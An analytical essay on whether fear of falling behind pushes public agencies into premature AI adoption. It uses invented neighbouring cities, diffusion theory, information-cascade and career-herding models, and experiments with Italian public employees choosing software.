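# How fear of falling behind drives premature AI adoption in public institutions

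## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Public institutions (government departments, local authorities, courts, police forces, public school systems and public health bodies) use artificial intelligence for many kinds of work, from answering residents' questions to looking for fraud in benefit claims. Critics often argue that these agencies adopt AI because they fear seeming outdated or losing ground to others, not because they have shown that they need it. A recent version of the argument is *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, which describes governments that "rush to adopt" AI in public services while an AI race puts pressure on regulators. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026), written for British officials, addresses the milder doubt that the technology is "a solution looking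 for a problem". A related argument concerns racing among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Racing means cutting time or effort spent on safety because a rival might get there first.

The claim about agencies is easier to examine through a single example. Tarrow, a city of 90,000 people, and its neighbour Belling are both invented. In March, Belling launches a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections and parking permits, and the regional paper prints a photograph of Belling's mayor beside the screen. Two weeks later, a Tarrow councillor asks in open session when Tarrow will have one. A vendor writes to Tarrow's mayor. The city manager requests a paper on the options from the head of customer service, whose callers wait eleven minutes on average. In October, the council signs a contract.

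So far, nobody could say whether fear of falling behind caused the purchase. Real cities do get into roughly this position, sometimes with an added complication. Landry (2026), in *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot*, reported in November that the Canadian city of Kamloops had built its own chatbot and was exploring whether it could sell it to other municipalities. If Belling did the same, the neighbour Tarrow might be copying would also be trying to sell to it.

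### Adoption, need and prematurity

Adoption proceeds from announcement through pilot, purchase and deployment to regular use. Tarrow's mayor could announce a chatbot in April, try it on parking permits in June, buy it in October and launch it in January, and most residents might still be phoning a year later. Fear could plausibly prompt the announcement without affecting any later stage. The statement that "agencies are adopting AI out of fear" therefore means little unless the stage is specified. Agencies can also reverse adoption through rollback, which means pausing, narrowing or ending a system after its pilot or deployment.

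Madan and Ashok (2024), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, separate adoption from an earlier process of comprehension, in which people in an organisation form a general idea of what a technology is for and whether they like it. If it looks promising, they then gather information and build a business case for it. So if Tarrow's officials had already decided in April that a modern city should have a chatbot, their September business case records their reasons for a choice they had already partly made.

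Demonstrated need has two parts: a documented problem, and evidence gathered before deployment that the tool addresses the problem better than the alternatives. Tarrow has a documented problem, an eleven-minute queue. It doesn't yet have the evidence, because nobody has compared the chatbot with two more people on the phones or a clearer web page about permits. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, points out that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. AI might well help with that problem, but the figure isn't evidence for any particular tool. Counting the tools a government has deployed, a habit Ramos objects to, doesn't provide that evidence either.

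Premature adoption is deployment before the agency has both evidence that the tool works for the task and the capacity to supervise and stop it. Capacity is easy to overlook because it concerns the buyer, not the product. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, treat responsible adoption as a matter of governance and ask whether an administration has the data, infrastructure and skills in place. Chu (2026), in *Between Hype and Reality*, makes a similar point about city halls, whose progress with AI is limited by their workers and operations. In Tarrow, the relevant questions are whether the permit page that the chatbot draws on is up to date, who notices when the chatbot quotes the wrong fee, and whether that person can switch it off on a Saturday. If Belling has good answers and Tarrow has none, the same product would be premature in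 Tarrow but not in Belling.

Whether an agency needs a tool is a separate question from whether it adopted the tool too early. If a city has a working chatbot and competent staff to run it but hardly any callers, it has wasted money without adopting prematurely. A city with a very long queue and a well-tested tool has still deployed too early if nobody there can supervise it. A pilot is not premature adoption as long as it stays a pilot, because piloting is one way an agency gets the evidence.

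### Fear of losing what, and to whom

Fear of falling behind is the expectation of losing standing, funds, residents or influence because others adopt first. This expectation may be accurate and need not involve anxiety, but specific people must hold it. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of how policies spread between American cities, Shipan and Volden (2008) acknowledge that "the city" is shorthand for the mayors, managers, council members and bureaucrats who make the decisions. Tarrow's mayor may dread the next election leaflet and its head of IT may worry about next year's budget, while the head of customer service is concerned only with the phones.

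The fear takes two forms that people often confuse. Competitive pressure comes from rivals who could take something of value, such as investment, budget or promotion. Reputational pressure is pressure to appear modern and competent to superiors, peers, the press or the public. Political scientists make much the same distinction. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) distinguish competition, where policymakers respond to places that compete with theirs for resources, from emulation, where they respond to what seems appropriate.

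If the region has one fund for digital services and Belling has applied for it, Tarrow is under competitive pressure. The councillor's question in open session creates reputational pressure, which would be just as strong if no fund existed. One way to tell the two apart is to look at whom the officials watch. Under competitive pressure they should watch whoever is after the same money, however obscure, while under reputational pressure they should watch the places their audience admires, which may be far away and not competing with Tarrow for anything. The distinction also affects how foolish the fear is. If the fund really does favour early adopters, buying early gets Tarrow a grant, though not a shorter queue.

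### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

Much of the research on agencies uses an older set of terms. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Powell (2023) summarised the answer in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on that work. Where competition is fierce and poor performers don't survive, this pressure alone makes organisations in the same niche more alike. Without it, they may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three further conditions holds.

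Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an agency, through common sources of formal or informal regulation. Tarrow would feel it if the regional government made a chatbot a condition of funding. Mimetic pressure comes from the example of peers and arises when success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Chatbots fit that condition rather well, because a fall in phone calls could mean that residents got their answers online or that they gave up. When nobody can say what a good result looks like, copying Belling is at least easy to defend. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through training, certification and shared ideas of good practice. It would reach Tarrow when its head of IT returns from a conference. A city council seems likely to feel all three pressures, since it will not go out of business over a bad website.

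Pressure can slow adoption as well as speed it up. Nikiforova and colleagues' examples of coercive pressure include data protection law and procurement rules, and their examples of normative pressure include fairness and auditability. All of these could slow a purchase. Powell says one of the criticisms he would now make of the original paper is that it left open what happens when the mechanisms work against each other.

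The labels also vary between authors. Madan and Ashok divide coercive pressure into "vertical" pressure from political mandates and funders, and "service" pressure from citizens who expect better service. They class rivalry for funds, residents and businesses as mimetic pressure. By these definitions, a finding that "coercive pressure" matters could mean that residents wanted shorter queues, which is close to the opposite of what the critics allege. It is clearer to reserve "coercive" for pressure from bodies with power over the agency, and to call residents' wishes public demand and rivalry competitive pressure.

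Fear of falling behind differs from all three pressures. An agency can obey an order or follow professional norms without expecting to lose out to others that move first. Mimetic pressure comes closest, but an official may copy another agency just to save effort.

### Four premises

With the terms fixed, the critics' claim turns out to need four separate things to be true.

1. Officials feel the pressure: they expect to lose something if others adopt first.
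2. The pressure changes decisions apart from need. With the same problem and the same evidence, they would have chosen differently, or later, had others not adopted.
3. The adoption that results is premature.
4. The results are worse than those of waiting or testing.

Each premise needs different evidence. Surveys, interviews and internal papers can show that officials feel pressure. To show that pressure changes decisions, researchers have to vary what other agencies do while holding need constant, or find a case where this happened by accident. Whether adoption was premature depends on what the agency knew and could do on the day of deployment. How the system later performs doesn't settle the question, because a careless purchase can turn out well. The last premise needs a comparison with agencies that waited or tested, including any harm from waiting, such as the extra year Tarrow's callers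 would spend in the queue if it held off for a year.

The premises must also hold for the same cases. Evidence that many officials are afraid and that many systems are premature does not show that the frightened officials bought the premature systems. Fear could even help. Perhaps Tarrow had neglected its phones for a decade, and embarrassment over Belling finally made the council run a proper pilot and buy something that worked. The pressure would then have changed the decision, but the rest of the critics' case would fail.

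### Rival explanations, and what they predict for Tarrow

The premise about changed decisions is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because at least five other things could have led Tarrow to buy.

Public demand is the most straightforward explanation. Madan and Ashok describe citizens who have grown used to digital and personalised service from private companies and expect the same from the state. If demand led Tarrow to buy its chatbot, the complaints should predate Belling's launch, the chatbot should cover the questions residents ask most, and the council would have bought something similar even if Belling had done nothing.

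If budget cuts were driving adoption instead, different people would push for it. *The public sector is on its knees* (2026), in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, adds in its headline that of course AI sounds appealing. In Tarrow, the finance director would be the sponsor, the case would rest on staff hours saved, and interest would fade if the money came back. Cuts can also make institutions look as if they are copying each other. If Belling and Tarrow lost the same grant in the same year, both might buy chatbots without either considering what the other was doing. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare such cases to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain.

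If orders from above were the cause, Tarrow's timing would follow a directive or a grant deadline rather than the photograph in the paper. Cities under the same regional government would adopt AI at about the same time, including those with no adopter nearby, and cities just over the border would not. But the regional government may have issued the order because it feared falling behind another region. In that case the fear would be real, but it would be the regional government's, and interviews in Tarrow's city hall would miss it.

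If vendor sales effort drives adoption, cities that a salesperson visited should buy while similar cities that weren't visited don't, and the product should match the vendor's catalogue better than it matches the call log. This explanation can also overlap with fear of falling behind. A vendor's most effective pitch may be that Belling already has the product, in which case the sales effort creates the pressure and works through fear. Madan and Ashok include a similar possibility in their model for consultants, who may influence officials directly and may also strengthen the other pressures on them.

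The remaining explanation is sensible learning from others, which looks the most like fear from the outside. Shipan and Volden distinguish learning from imitation by what the policymaker focuses on. A learner looks at the action, including whether the policy worked and what it cost, while an imitator looks at the actor and wants to resemble it. In their example, a child learns not to touch a hot burner by seeing someone else get burned, but imitates an older brother by jumping off the garage roof because he did.

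If Tarrow's officials wanted to learn from Belling, they would ask for its error logs and call figures, wait for them if none existed yet, and take lessons from unglamorous places as readily as from admired ones. Their choice would reveal their motive if Belling's chatbot performed badly but the press kept praising the city, and only people who asked for the figures knew about the problems. They would then drop the plan if they were trying to learn, but go ahead if they were protecting their reputation.

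Two things make this line hard to draw. First, success can mean several things, and Maggetti and Gilardi include political support among them. A mayor who sees from Belling that chatbots win votes has learned something true, but it has no bearing on whether Tarrow needs one. Second, where success is hard to measure, policymakers may reasonably take it as a good sign that many places have adopted a policy and few have dropped it. Shipan and Volden accept this shortcut as a form of learning. The inference is fair for smoking bans that have stood for twenty years but poor for a chatbot launched in March, because nobody has had time to drop it.

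All of these explanations fit the fact that Tarrow bought after Belling launched. Shipan and Volden note that learning, competition, imitation and coercion each typically make adoption more likely once neighbours have adopted, so finding a neighbour effect does not identify its cause. Maggetti and Gilardi add that nearness can reflect several of these mechanisms, and that a count of earlier adopters does not measure norms directly. They argue that a measure of learning has to include how well the policy did elsewhere, a measure of competition has to identify the actual competitors, and a measure of emulation has to capture how adoption by others changes what seems appropriate.

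They offer a useful sign of that last kind of change, a shift in the burden of proof. As chatbots go from novel to normal, the job of making the case in Tarrow moves from the person who wants one to the person who doesn't. If the council minutes show that shift while the queue and the evidence about chatbots stay the same, reputational pressure becomes much more believable.

### Why talk of "falling behind" is weak evidence

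The minutes will very likely contain the phrase "falling behind". Suppose Tarrow's head of customer service tells the council that the city is falling behind. She may believe it but want the chatbot entirely because of the queue, having learned over the years that councillors ignore waiting times and respond to mentions of Belling. In that case her words helped to win the vote, and they may be evidence about the councillors, but they are not her reason for proposing the purchase. Or she may be repeating the vendor's slides, or explaining afterwards a decision that the finance director made because of cost.

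If a council's records don't mention fear of falling behind, that is also weak evidence that fear played no part. Officials know that saving 4,000 staff hours looks more respectable in a business case than sparing the mayor embarrassment, so a council that adopted AI out of fear could leave records that cite efficiency savings instead.

The phrase needs a comparison, because councils that decline to buy may talk about falling behind just as often. If they do, the phrase doesn't distinguish Tarrow from them. Private messages from before the decision would be better evidence than speeches made after it, and what officials did would be better still. For example, Tarrow might have planned a three-month pilot, then cancelled it in the week after the photograph appeared, even though the phone queue hadn't grown and there was no new evidence about the product. That would be a much better reason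 to suspect fear than anything said in the chamber.

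## Why agencies copy one another

If Tarrow did cancel its pilot in the week after the photograph appeared, that would suggest Belling's launch changed the decision, but it wouldn't explain how. The council might have wanted the city to look modern. Officials might have reasoned that Belling knew something they didn't. The head of IT might have dreaded being the only one in the region without a chatbot, or the mayor might have wanted a grant. Social scientists have a theory for each of these motives, and the theories lead to different predictions about what would happen next, including whether anyone in Tarrow would use the chatbot.

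### Looking modern

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations keep adding departments, programmes and procedures that seem to coordinate little of their work. Researchers who watched organisations at work kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to catch anything. These findings conflicted with the standard account, which held that organisations set up formal arrangements because they coordinate work efficiently.

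Meyer and Rowan argue that people come to see some practices as the proper way to run an organisation. Organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the practices work. Their examples include technologies such as data processing. They write that such techniques "establish an organization as appropriate, rational, and modern", and that using them also protects it from accusations of negligence.

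The approved practice may get in the way of the actual work, however, so organisations keep the two separate. In Tarrow, the chatbot would appear on the home page and in the annual report while the phone staff went on answering the same calls as before. Nobody would commission an evaluation, since the city already has what it wanted from the chatbot and a bad result could only take that away. This happens only when the audience has something to give and judges agencies by what they have installed, without looking closely at results.

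In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of how civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit, spread among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere cities could choose, and before about 1915 a city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted the reform, which fits cities using it to deal with particular problems. Later those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that merit hiring had become something a proper city was expected to have.

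That conclusion rests on city characteristics ceasing to predict adoption, which could have happened for other reasons. By 1915 the cities with the most obvious need had perhaps already adopted, leaving a group so alike that no characteristic would predict much. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, a later study, also casts doubt on the conclusion. It analysed how long each of 252 cities went without a merit system between 1900 and 1940, and found that city size, the share of foreign-born residents, the length of officials' terms, the method of election and state rules all helped to determine when reform came. The two findings can both be right, because a characteristic can matter over the forty years as a whole and still stop mattering towards the end. But the claim that early adopters were solving problems and late adopters were only keeping up appearances is less secure than its fame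 suggests.

Adoption for show is also a poor explanation for some kinds of AI. A benefits office that starts scoring claims for fraud without telling anyone gains no public standing from it. A tool that staff ignore wastes money but can't wrongly refuse anybody's claim, so the systems that do the most damage are presumably those that really changed the work. Meyer and Rowan's theory accounts for those systems least well, which is awkward for the critics.

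### Treating other agencies' choices as evidence

In an information cascade, each decision-maker follows earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can arise among people who place no value on conformity.

In their simplest model, applied here to cities, each city decides in turn whether to adopt a tool. Before any trials, the tool is equally likely to be worth having or not, and its worth is the same for every city. Each city runs a private trial and can see whether earlier cities adopted the tool, but not what their trials showed. If the evidence balances exactly, the city flips a coin.

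Say that trials point the right way 70% of the time and that the tool is in fact good. Belling goes first and does what its trial suggests. Tarrow can infer Belling's result from Belling's choice. If Tarrow's own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If the results conflict, they cancel out and Tarrow flips the coin. After these two cities have chosen, there are three possibilities:

- Both adopt, with probability 0.595. Either both trials went well (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or only Belling's did and the coin favoured adoption (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105).
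- Both refuse, with probability 0.195. Either both trials misled them (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or only Belling's did and the coin favoured refusal (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105).
- They split, with probability 0.21.

A third invented city, Corwick, chooses next. If Belling and Tarrow both adopted, Corwick knows that Belling's trial went well and that Tarrow's probably did too. One bad trial of its own doesn't outweigh that, so Corwick adopts whatever its trial shows. The next city therefore learns nothing from Corwick's choice. It is in the same position as Corwick was, so it adopts too, as does every city after it. If only one of Belling and Tarrow adopted, their choices cancel out, and Corwick has only its own trial to go on, as Belling did.

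Cascades start quickly, and the chance that none has started after ten cities is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. Of the cascades that start, 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%, are wrong. A city that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so joining a cascade of hundreds is only slightly safer than acting alone. If three cities shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 22% of the time, less often than a cascade of any length. With 101 cities sharing results, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. An unbroken run of 300 adopters gives a newcomer little more evidence than one good trial, even though it looks like 300 recommendations.

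If Corwick's trial went badly after two neighbours had adopted the tool, the chance that the tool is good would still be 57%, so adopting it would be the better bet. Officials can thus copy their neighbours against their own evidence without any fear of falling behind, and a researcher who finds such copying hasn't yet shown that fear caused it. The cascade model explains mass reluctance just as easily as mass enthusiasm, because a good tool has the same 25% chance of setting off a wrong cascade, in which every city refuses it because the first two did.

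Because a cascade rests on so few trials, it is easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, even if it is weaker than a single private trial, can make the next chooser consult its own results again. They calculate that if trials are right 75% of the time and nobody publishes anything, the thousandth chooser is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. The figure rises to 98% if an average of ten results are published along the way. One of their illustrations is a New Mexico village of 84 growers, where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. However, these growers had eaten the corn themselves, which gave them much stronger evidence than a weak public signal.

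Real agencies differ from the model in two important ways. First, they can choose how widely to adopt a tool. A city can try a chatbot on parking permits alone or install it everywhere. If the scale of adoption reflects how well the trial went, later cities can infer the result, and in the basic model the herding stops. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that herds can still persist if the model doesn't assume that investors move in a fixed order. Second, refusals are harder to see, which probably makes herding worse. In the model everyone sees them, but a city that tries a tool and declines it seldom publicizes the decision. Officials do telephone each other, which helps.

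Studies of expert committees give some idea of how much herding to expect. The panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs used to vote one member at a time, until worries about herding led the agency to switch to simultaneous votes in 2007. According to *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only around 9% of the sequential votes were actual herding. The effect was therefore modest among specialists with the evidence in front of them. It might be larger among city officials who know less about the product, but that is a guess. It is also unclear from the votes whether panellists follow colleagues because the earlier votes are informative or because it is unpleasant to be the only one who got it wrong.

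### Protecting a career

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents another economic model, in which managers may copy each other's investments and ignore good information of their own because they fear that being wrong alone would hurt their reputations in the labour market. Copying is then rational for the manager, even though it is bad for everyone else.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Smart managers receive useful information and dumb ones receive noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. Employers judge each manager's ability from what both chose and how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see the same misleading signs. If both managers invest and fail, employers can blame signs that would have fooled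 even smart managers. If one manager fails after doing the opposite of a colleague who turned out to be right, employers are more likely to conclude that the manager was acting on noise.

Managers have reason to copy one another even when they can't share the blame, though sharing it strengthens the effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that Scharfstein and Stein needed shared mistakes only because of a special assumption about the initial odds. Without it, the second manager copies the first even if their errors are unrelated, because a reputation depends on having been right and the first manager's choice is a clue to what will turn out right.

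Their version exposes an important danger for public agencies, which is that an official can have reason to adopt a tool even when adoption loses money on average. In an invented example that meets their conditions, a tool has a 60% chance of working, saves a city 1 million if it works and costs 3 million if it fails. Trials are again right 70% of the time. Belling's trial goes well, which raises the chance of success to 78% and makes adoption barely worthwhile. Tarrow's trial then goes badly. The two results cancel out, so the chance of success returns to 60%, and adopting would cost Tarrow 600,000 on average. But an official judged only on whether the decision proved correct would still do better to adopt, because the tool is more likely to work than to fail, even though residents would bear the larger loss if it failed.

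When gains and losses are equal, by contrast, careerists and honest learners in this simple model behave identically, so adoption dates make it very hard to tell them apart. *Strength in Numbers in Policymaking* (Boskovic, Byrne and Magesan, 2012) separates them using Canadian provinces' decisions about which medicines public insurance should cover. Learning from other provinces had little effect, but career concerns made decisions considerably more alike. *Herding Among Bureaucrats* (Magesan, 2012) reports the same for the opinions of the officials who advise on coverage, but its data concern the same kind of decision, so the two papers are better counted as one finding. That finding is probably the most direct evidence that public officials copy to avoid standing alone. However, it comes from a field with formal evidence reviews, and a drug works much the same way in Alberta as in Ontario.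 A chatbot depends far more on local web pages and staff, so officials may have less to learn from neighbours and more room for excuses.

Whether career worries push officials to adopt AI or to wait depends largely on what other agencies are doing. When no city in the region has a chatbot, the official who buys one takes all the blame if it misquotes a fee. Once chatbots are normal, the burden of proof shifts to those without one, as Maggetti and Gilardi described, so a timid official who blocked AI one year can rush it through the next.

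The model has trouble explaining first adopters such as Belling, because they have no earlier adopter to point to if the project fails. *Reputation-concerned policy makers and institutional status quo bias* (Fu and Li, 2014) offers an explanation. In its model, politicians know how able they are but the public doesn't. Keeping the status quo doesn't test ability, but a reform needs skill to succeed, so able politicians are more willing to launch one. A weak politician then launches one too, despite the poor odds, because doing nothing would suggest a lack of ability.

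Fu and Li also find that weak politicians take more risks when the public learns more about the reforms they passed up, and fewer when it learns more about how reforms performed. The question in Tarrow's council chamber about when the city will have a chatbot is a harmful kind of openness, while a monthly count of wrong answers would be useful. Fu and Li propose a rule that blocks reforms below a certain standard, even though it will stop some good ones. The rule also gives weak politicians a respectable reason to leave things alone.

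Writers disagree about which officials are most likely to copy. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with high reputations copy less, because they trust their own judgment more and can survive a failure. Others have expected the opposite, reasoning that people with high reputations have more to lose.

### Competing for a prize

Adopting AI later than others sometimes costs an agency funding. Suppose two agencies are the only applicants for a digital services grant of 1 million, and the regional government favours whichever has a working system. If both take their time, or both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, its chance is 80%. Rushing costs an average of 200,000 in errors and repairs that a proper pilot would have prevented.

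Tarrow should rush whether or not Belling does. Rushing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% if Belling waits, and from 20% to 50% if Belling rushes. Either way, the increase is worth 300,000 and rushing costs 200,000. Belling's calculation is the same, so both rush, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and each is 200,000 poorer than if both had waited. Neither city has misjudged the technology or worried about its image, and Tarrow might even know that the chatbot is mediocre.

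Rivalry can explain why agencies adopt AI before they need it only if there is a real prize for adopting early and officials think it outweighs the drawbacks of haste. When those conditions hold, rivalry is the simplest explanation. But many public bodies have no obvious rival. A court doesn't lose cases to the court in the next county because that one has better software, and few families will move to another town because of a chatbot. Public bodies may still compete for budget, staff or investment, but a researcher has to identify the rivals.

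### The case for copying

Copying is often reasonable, though critics tend to treat it as a failure of judgment. A city like Tarrow, with 90,000 people, can't evaluate a language model properly. Its own trial would be small, run by people with other jobs, and right perhaps 70% of the time with luck. Neighbours who have already bought the product have information that Tarrow could never produce itself. Even in the cascade model, where followers learn only who adopted, a follower is right slightly more often than a city acting alone. Real followers can learn much more, because they can see error logs and hire someone who has run the system before. They can also buy a version with the worst faults removed. Cities that use the same product can share training and bargain together over the price.

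If every city insisted on its own evidence for every tool, most would either do nothing or spend more on evaluation than the tool could save. *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices* (Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2018), which mainly reports trials with public employees, notes that learning from peers is a rule of thumb for coping with uncertainty and can lead to good decisions when the peers perform well. It goes wrong when organisations import a practice without checking that it suits their circumstances, when stress leads them to copy whoever seems most successful instead of searching for the best practice, or when a practice seems so legitimate that nobody compares it with the alternatives.

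Copying is a good policy for Tarrow when the earlier cities did their own research, do similar work and can show results. If they were copying too, Tarrow learns much less from them than its officials think. When Tarrow copies, it also adds nothing that the next city, Corwick, can learn from. Tarrow has no reason to consider this loss, because it falls on Corwick.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that choosers may do better as a group if some of them decide before anyone can see what the others did. For chatbots, several cities could run pilots at the same time and publish the results together, much as members of the American drug panels now vote simultaneously. Other cities could then reasonably copy the pilot cities.

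### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Adoption dates alone can't show why agencies copy one another. Tolbert and Zucker found that city characteristics stopped predicting adoption. That would happen if officials were seeking legitimacy, but it would also happen in a cascade, where late choosers also disregard their own circumstances. Researchers can distinguish the motives when something changes that matters to officials with one motive but not to those with another.

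| What to observe | Looking modern | Learning from choices | Protecting a career | Competing for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom officials watch | Places their audience admires | Anyone likely to have good information | Peers their superiors compare them with | Whoever wants the same prize |
| A sound public evaluation finds that the tool fails | Adoption continues while the tool still looks modern | Adoption drops quickly | Adoption drops once superiors would blame an adopter | Adoption continues if launching still wins |
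| Only the body awarding the prize will know who adopted | Adoption falls | Little change | Adoption falls | Little change |
| The prize goes away | Little change | Little change | Little change | Adoption falls |
| After the purchase | Light use and vague evaluation | Use that depends on how well the tool works | Enough activity to defend the decision | Effort until the award, then less |

How agencies respond to bad news is probably the most informative of these tests. Researchers can look for that response in public records, for example after a respected auditor reports that chatbots in six cities gave wrong answers about fees. Checking whether agencies adopt AI even when no one will know would be a clearer test of whether reputation motivates them, but it is harder to arrange because agencies rarely buy anything in secret.

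The causes of adoption may also change as a wave spreads. Belling could have launched its chatbot to win a grant. Tarrow, unaware of the grant, could have taken the launch as a sign that the product worked. Corwick's head of IT could then have bought a chatbot because two neighbours had one and the chief executive had started asking about it. Researchers interviewing staff in Corwick would find plenty of fear of falling behind, even though the wave began with a grant.

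## Experiments on choosing what others choose

Interviews in Corwick can't show what its officials would have done if Belling and Tarrow had bought nothing, but experiments can come closer. Researchers have run them with public employees choosing software, councillors reading their town's accounts, and company executives planning investments in AI, though none quite tests how public officials decide whether to adopt AI.

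### Two software packages

Bellé and colleagues ran eight randomised trials with 764 Italian public employees. In the first, 204 people imagined that they ran a school district and had to buy one of two management packages, Sigma or Orion. The packages cost the same, the education ministry had approved both, and there was no evidence that either was better. A control group heard nothing more. Everyone else also heard either that ministry guidelines suggested Orion (coercive pressure), that all the districts with the best national reputation would adopt it (mimetic pressure), or that the superintendents' professional association suggested it (normative pressure).

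In the control group, 43.6% chose Orion, compared with 85.7% of those who heard about the ministry, 85.0% of those who heard about the reputable districts and 80.9% of those who heard about the association. The effects of the three kinds of pressure were statistically indistinguishable.

The next trial gave 396 new participants the same choice, except that Orion performed slightly worse than Sigma. Only 11.9% of the control group chose Orion, compared with 41.3% under the ministry's guidelines, 33.3% when reputable districts would adopt it and 24.0% when the association suggested it. Hearing about the reputable districts therefore led about one person in five to choose the worse product, though two-thirds of that group still chose the better one. The ministry had a larger effect than the association, but the effect of the reputable districts couldn't be distinguished from either.

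One group of 164 people took part in the other six trials. They either recommended one of the two packages for their own organisation or chose one of two training courses to attend. For the courses, the encouragement came from the head of human resources, from their best colleagues or from people with a similar education or career. The encouraged option was always slightly worse, but participants learned this in different ways.

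The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing Orion are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, and the odds ratio divides those odds by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no effect. An asterisk marks results that meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Choice, and how participants learned that one option was worse | Ministry or head of human resources | Reputable organisations or best colleagues | Professional association or similar people |
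|---|---|---|---|
| Software, one sentence (396 people) | 5.21* | 3.71* | 2.35* |
| Software, one sentence (164 people) | 5.06* | 8.32* | 4.58* |
| Training, one sentence | 6.26* | 3.40* | 1.89 |
| Software, weaknesses listed in words | 3.85* | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Training, weaknesses listed in words | 3.76* | 3.88* | 2.14 |
| Software, table of scores | 1.94 | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| Training, table of scores | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.56 |
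| All seven trials combined | 3.64* | 3.33* | 2.37* |

Across all three pressures and all seven trials with a worse option, the combined odds ratio for choosing that option was 3.06. If 11.9% of people would have chosen it without pressure, an odds ratio of 3.06 raises the share to about 29%, which is less than three times as many. The combined figure is also less reliable than it looks, because six of the seven trials used the same 164 people.

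Bellé and colleagues kept the gap between the options small, partly because a large one would have been unrealistic, so their results don't show that officials would follow admired peers into buying something that plainly doesn't work.

### Did the numbers remove the pressure?

In the last pair of trials, participants saw scores out of 100. Sigma scored two points higher than Orion on ease of use (74 to 72), speed, accuracy and technical support. None of the pressures had a statistically significant effect in these trials. Bellé and colleagues conclude that people are no longer at risk of following others towards an option once they have worked out from numbers that it is worse.

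The evidence for this is weak, though it would be very useful to Tarrow if it were right, since a table of test scores is easy to show a council. The 164 people were split among four groups of only about 40 each. For software that reputable organisations would adopt, the estimated odds ratio was 2.16, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 6. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as in the trial with 396 people. The software estimates for the ministry and the association were also well above 1.

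The training results fit the paper's conclusion better, since two of the three estimates were almost exactly 1. The six odds ratios from the score-table trials have a geometric mean of about 1.6, compared with about 3.7 for the twelve from the same people's other trials. The tables probably weakened the pressure, but the trials don't show that the tables removed it.

Practice may account for some of the drop. If participants took the trials in numerical order, they had already chosen between Sigma and Orion twice before they saw the scores, and had learned both times that Orion was worse. The tables also made the choice unusually easy, since one option was better on every row and the scores came from "an entirely reliable independent agency". A council comparing real chatbots is more likely to find that one is faster and the other more accurate, and to be relying on the vendors' figures.

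### Was it a mistake to follow?

Whether choosing Orion was a mistake depends on how strong the other districts' choice was as evidence. In the opening trial, people had no other evidence. A superintendent who knows nothing else about two packages is sensible to pick the one that well-run districts are buying, as Corwick was to join the cascade. The jump from 43.6% to 85.0% could therefore reflect learning, a wish to look respectable, or both.

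Participants in the trial with 396 people could still have had a sensible reason to choose Orion when it was worse, because they didn't learn what it was worse at. The reputable districts might have known something that the performance rating left out. When Bellé and colleagues asked the third group why they would follow a recommendation for an inferior product, several people reasoned this way. One suggested that staff might already know how to use the weaker package and would need retraining to use the better one. Another said that a scooter is a better buy than a big motorbike for someone who only rides around the city centre. Some wanted to use whatever most of their colleagues used, which can be an advantage if offices share training or exchange files.

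This defence is weaker for the trials that listed Orion's weaknesses in words. Participants read that the packages were "completely identical" apart from ease of use, speed, accuracy and technical support, and that Orion was slightly inferior on all four. The odds of choosing Orion were still about three times higher when reputable organisations would adopt it, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Compatibility might justify that choice, but it hardly applies to a training course, and people were still more likely to choose the worse course when their best colleagues would attend it. They may have wanted to spend the time with those colleagues, which is also a reasonable motive.

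A few answers were about safety. One person would follow the ministry's recommendation of a worse product "to feel safer and more guaranteed", and another liked guidelines because they help civil servants avoid lawsuits. These reasons sound more like protecting a career than learning. But both were about the ministry, not peers, and Bellé and colleagues didn't count how many people gave each kind of reason. People explaining why they would follow bad advice may also prefer reasons that make them look thoughtful.

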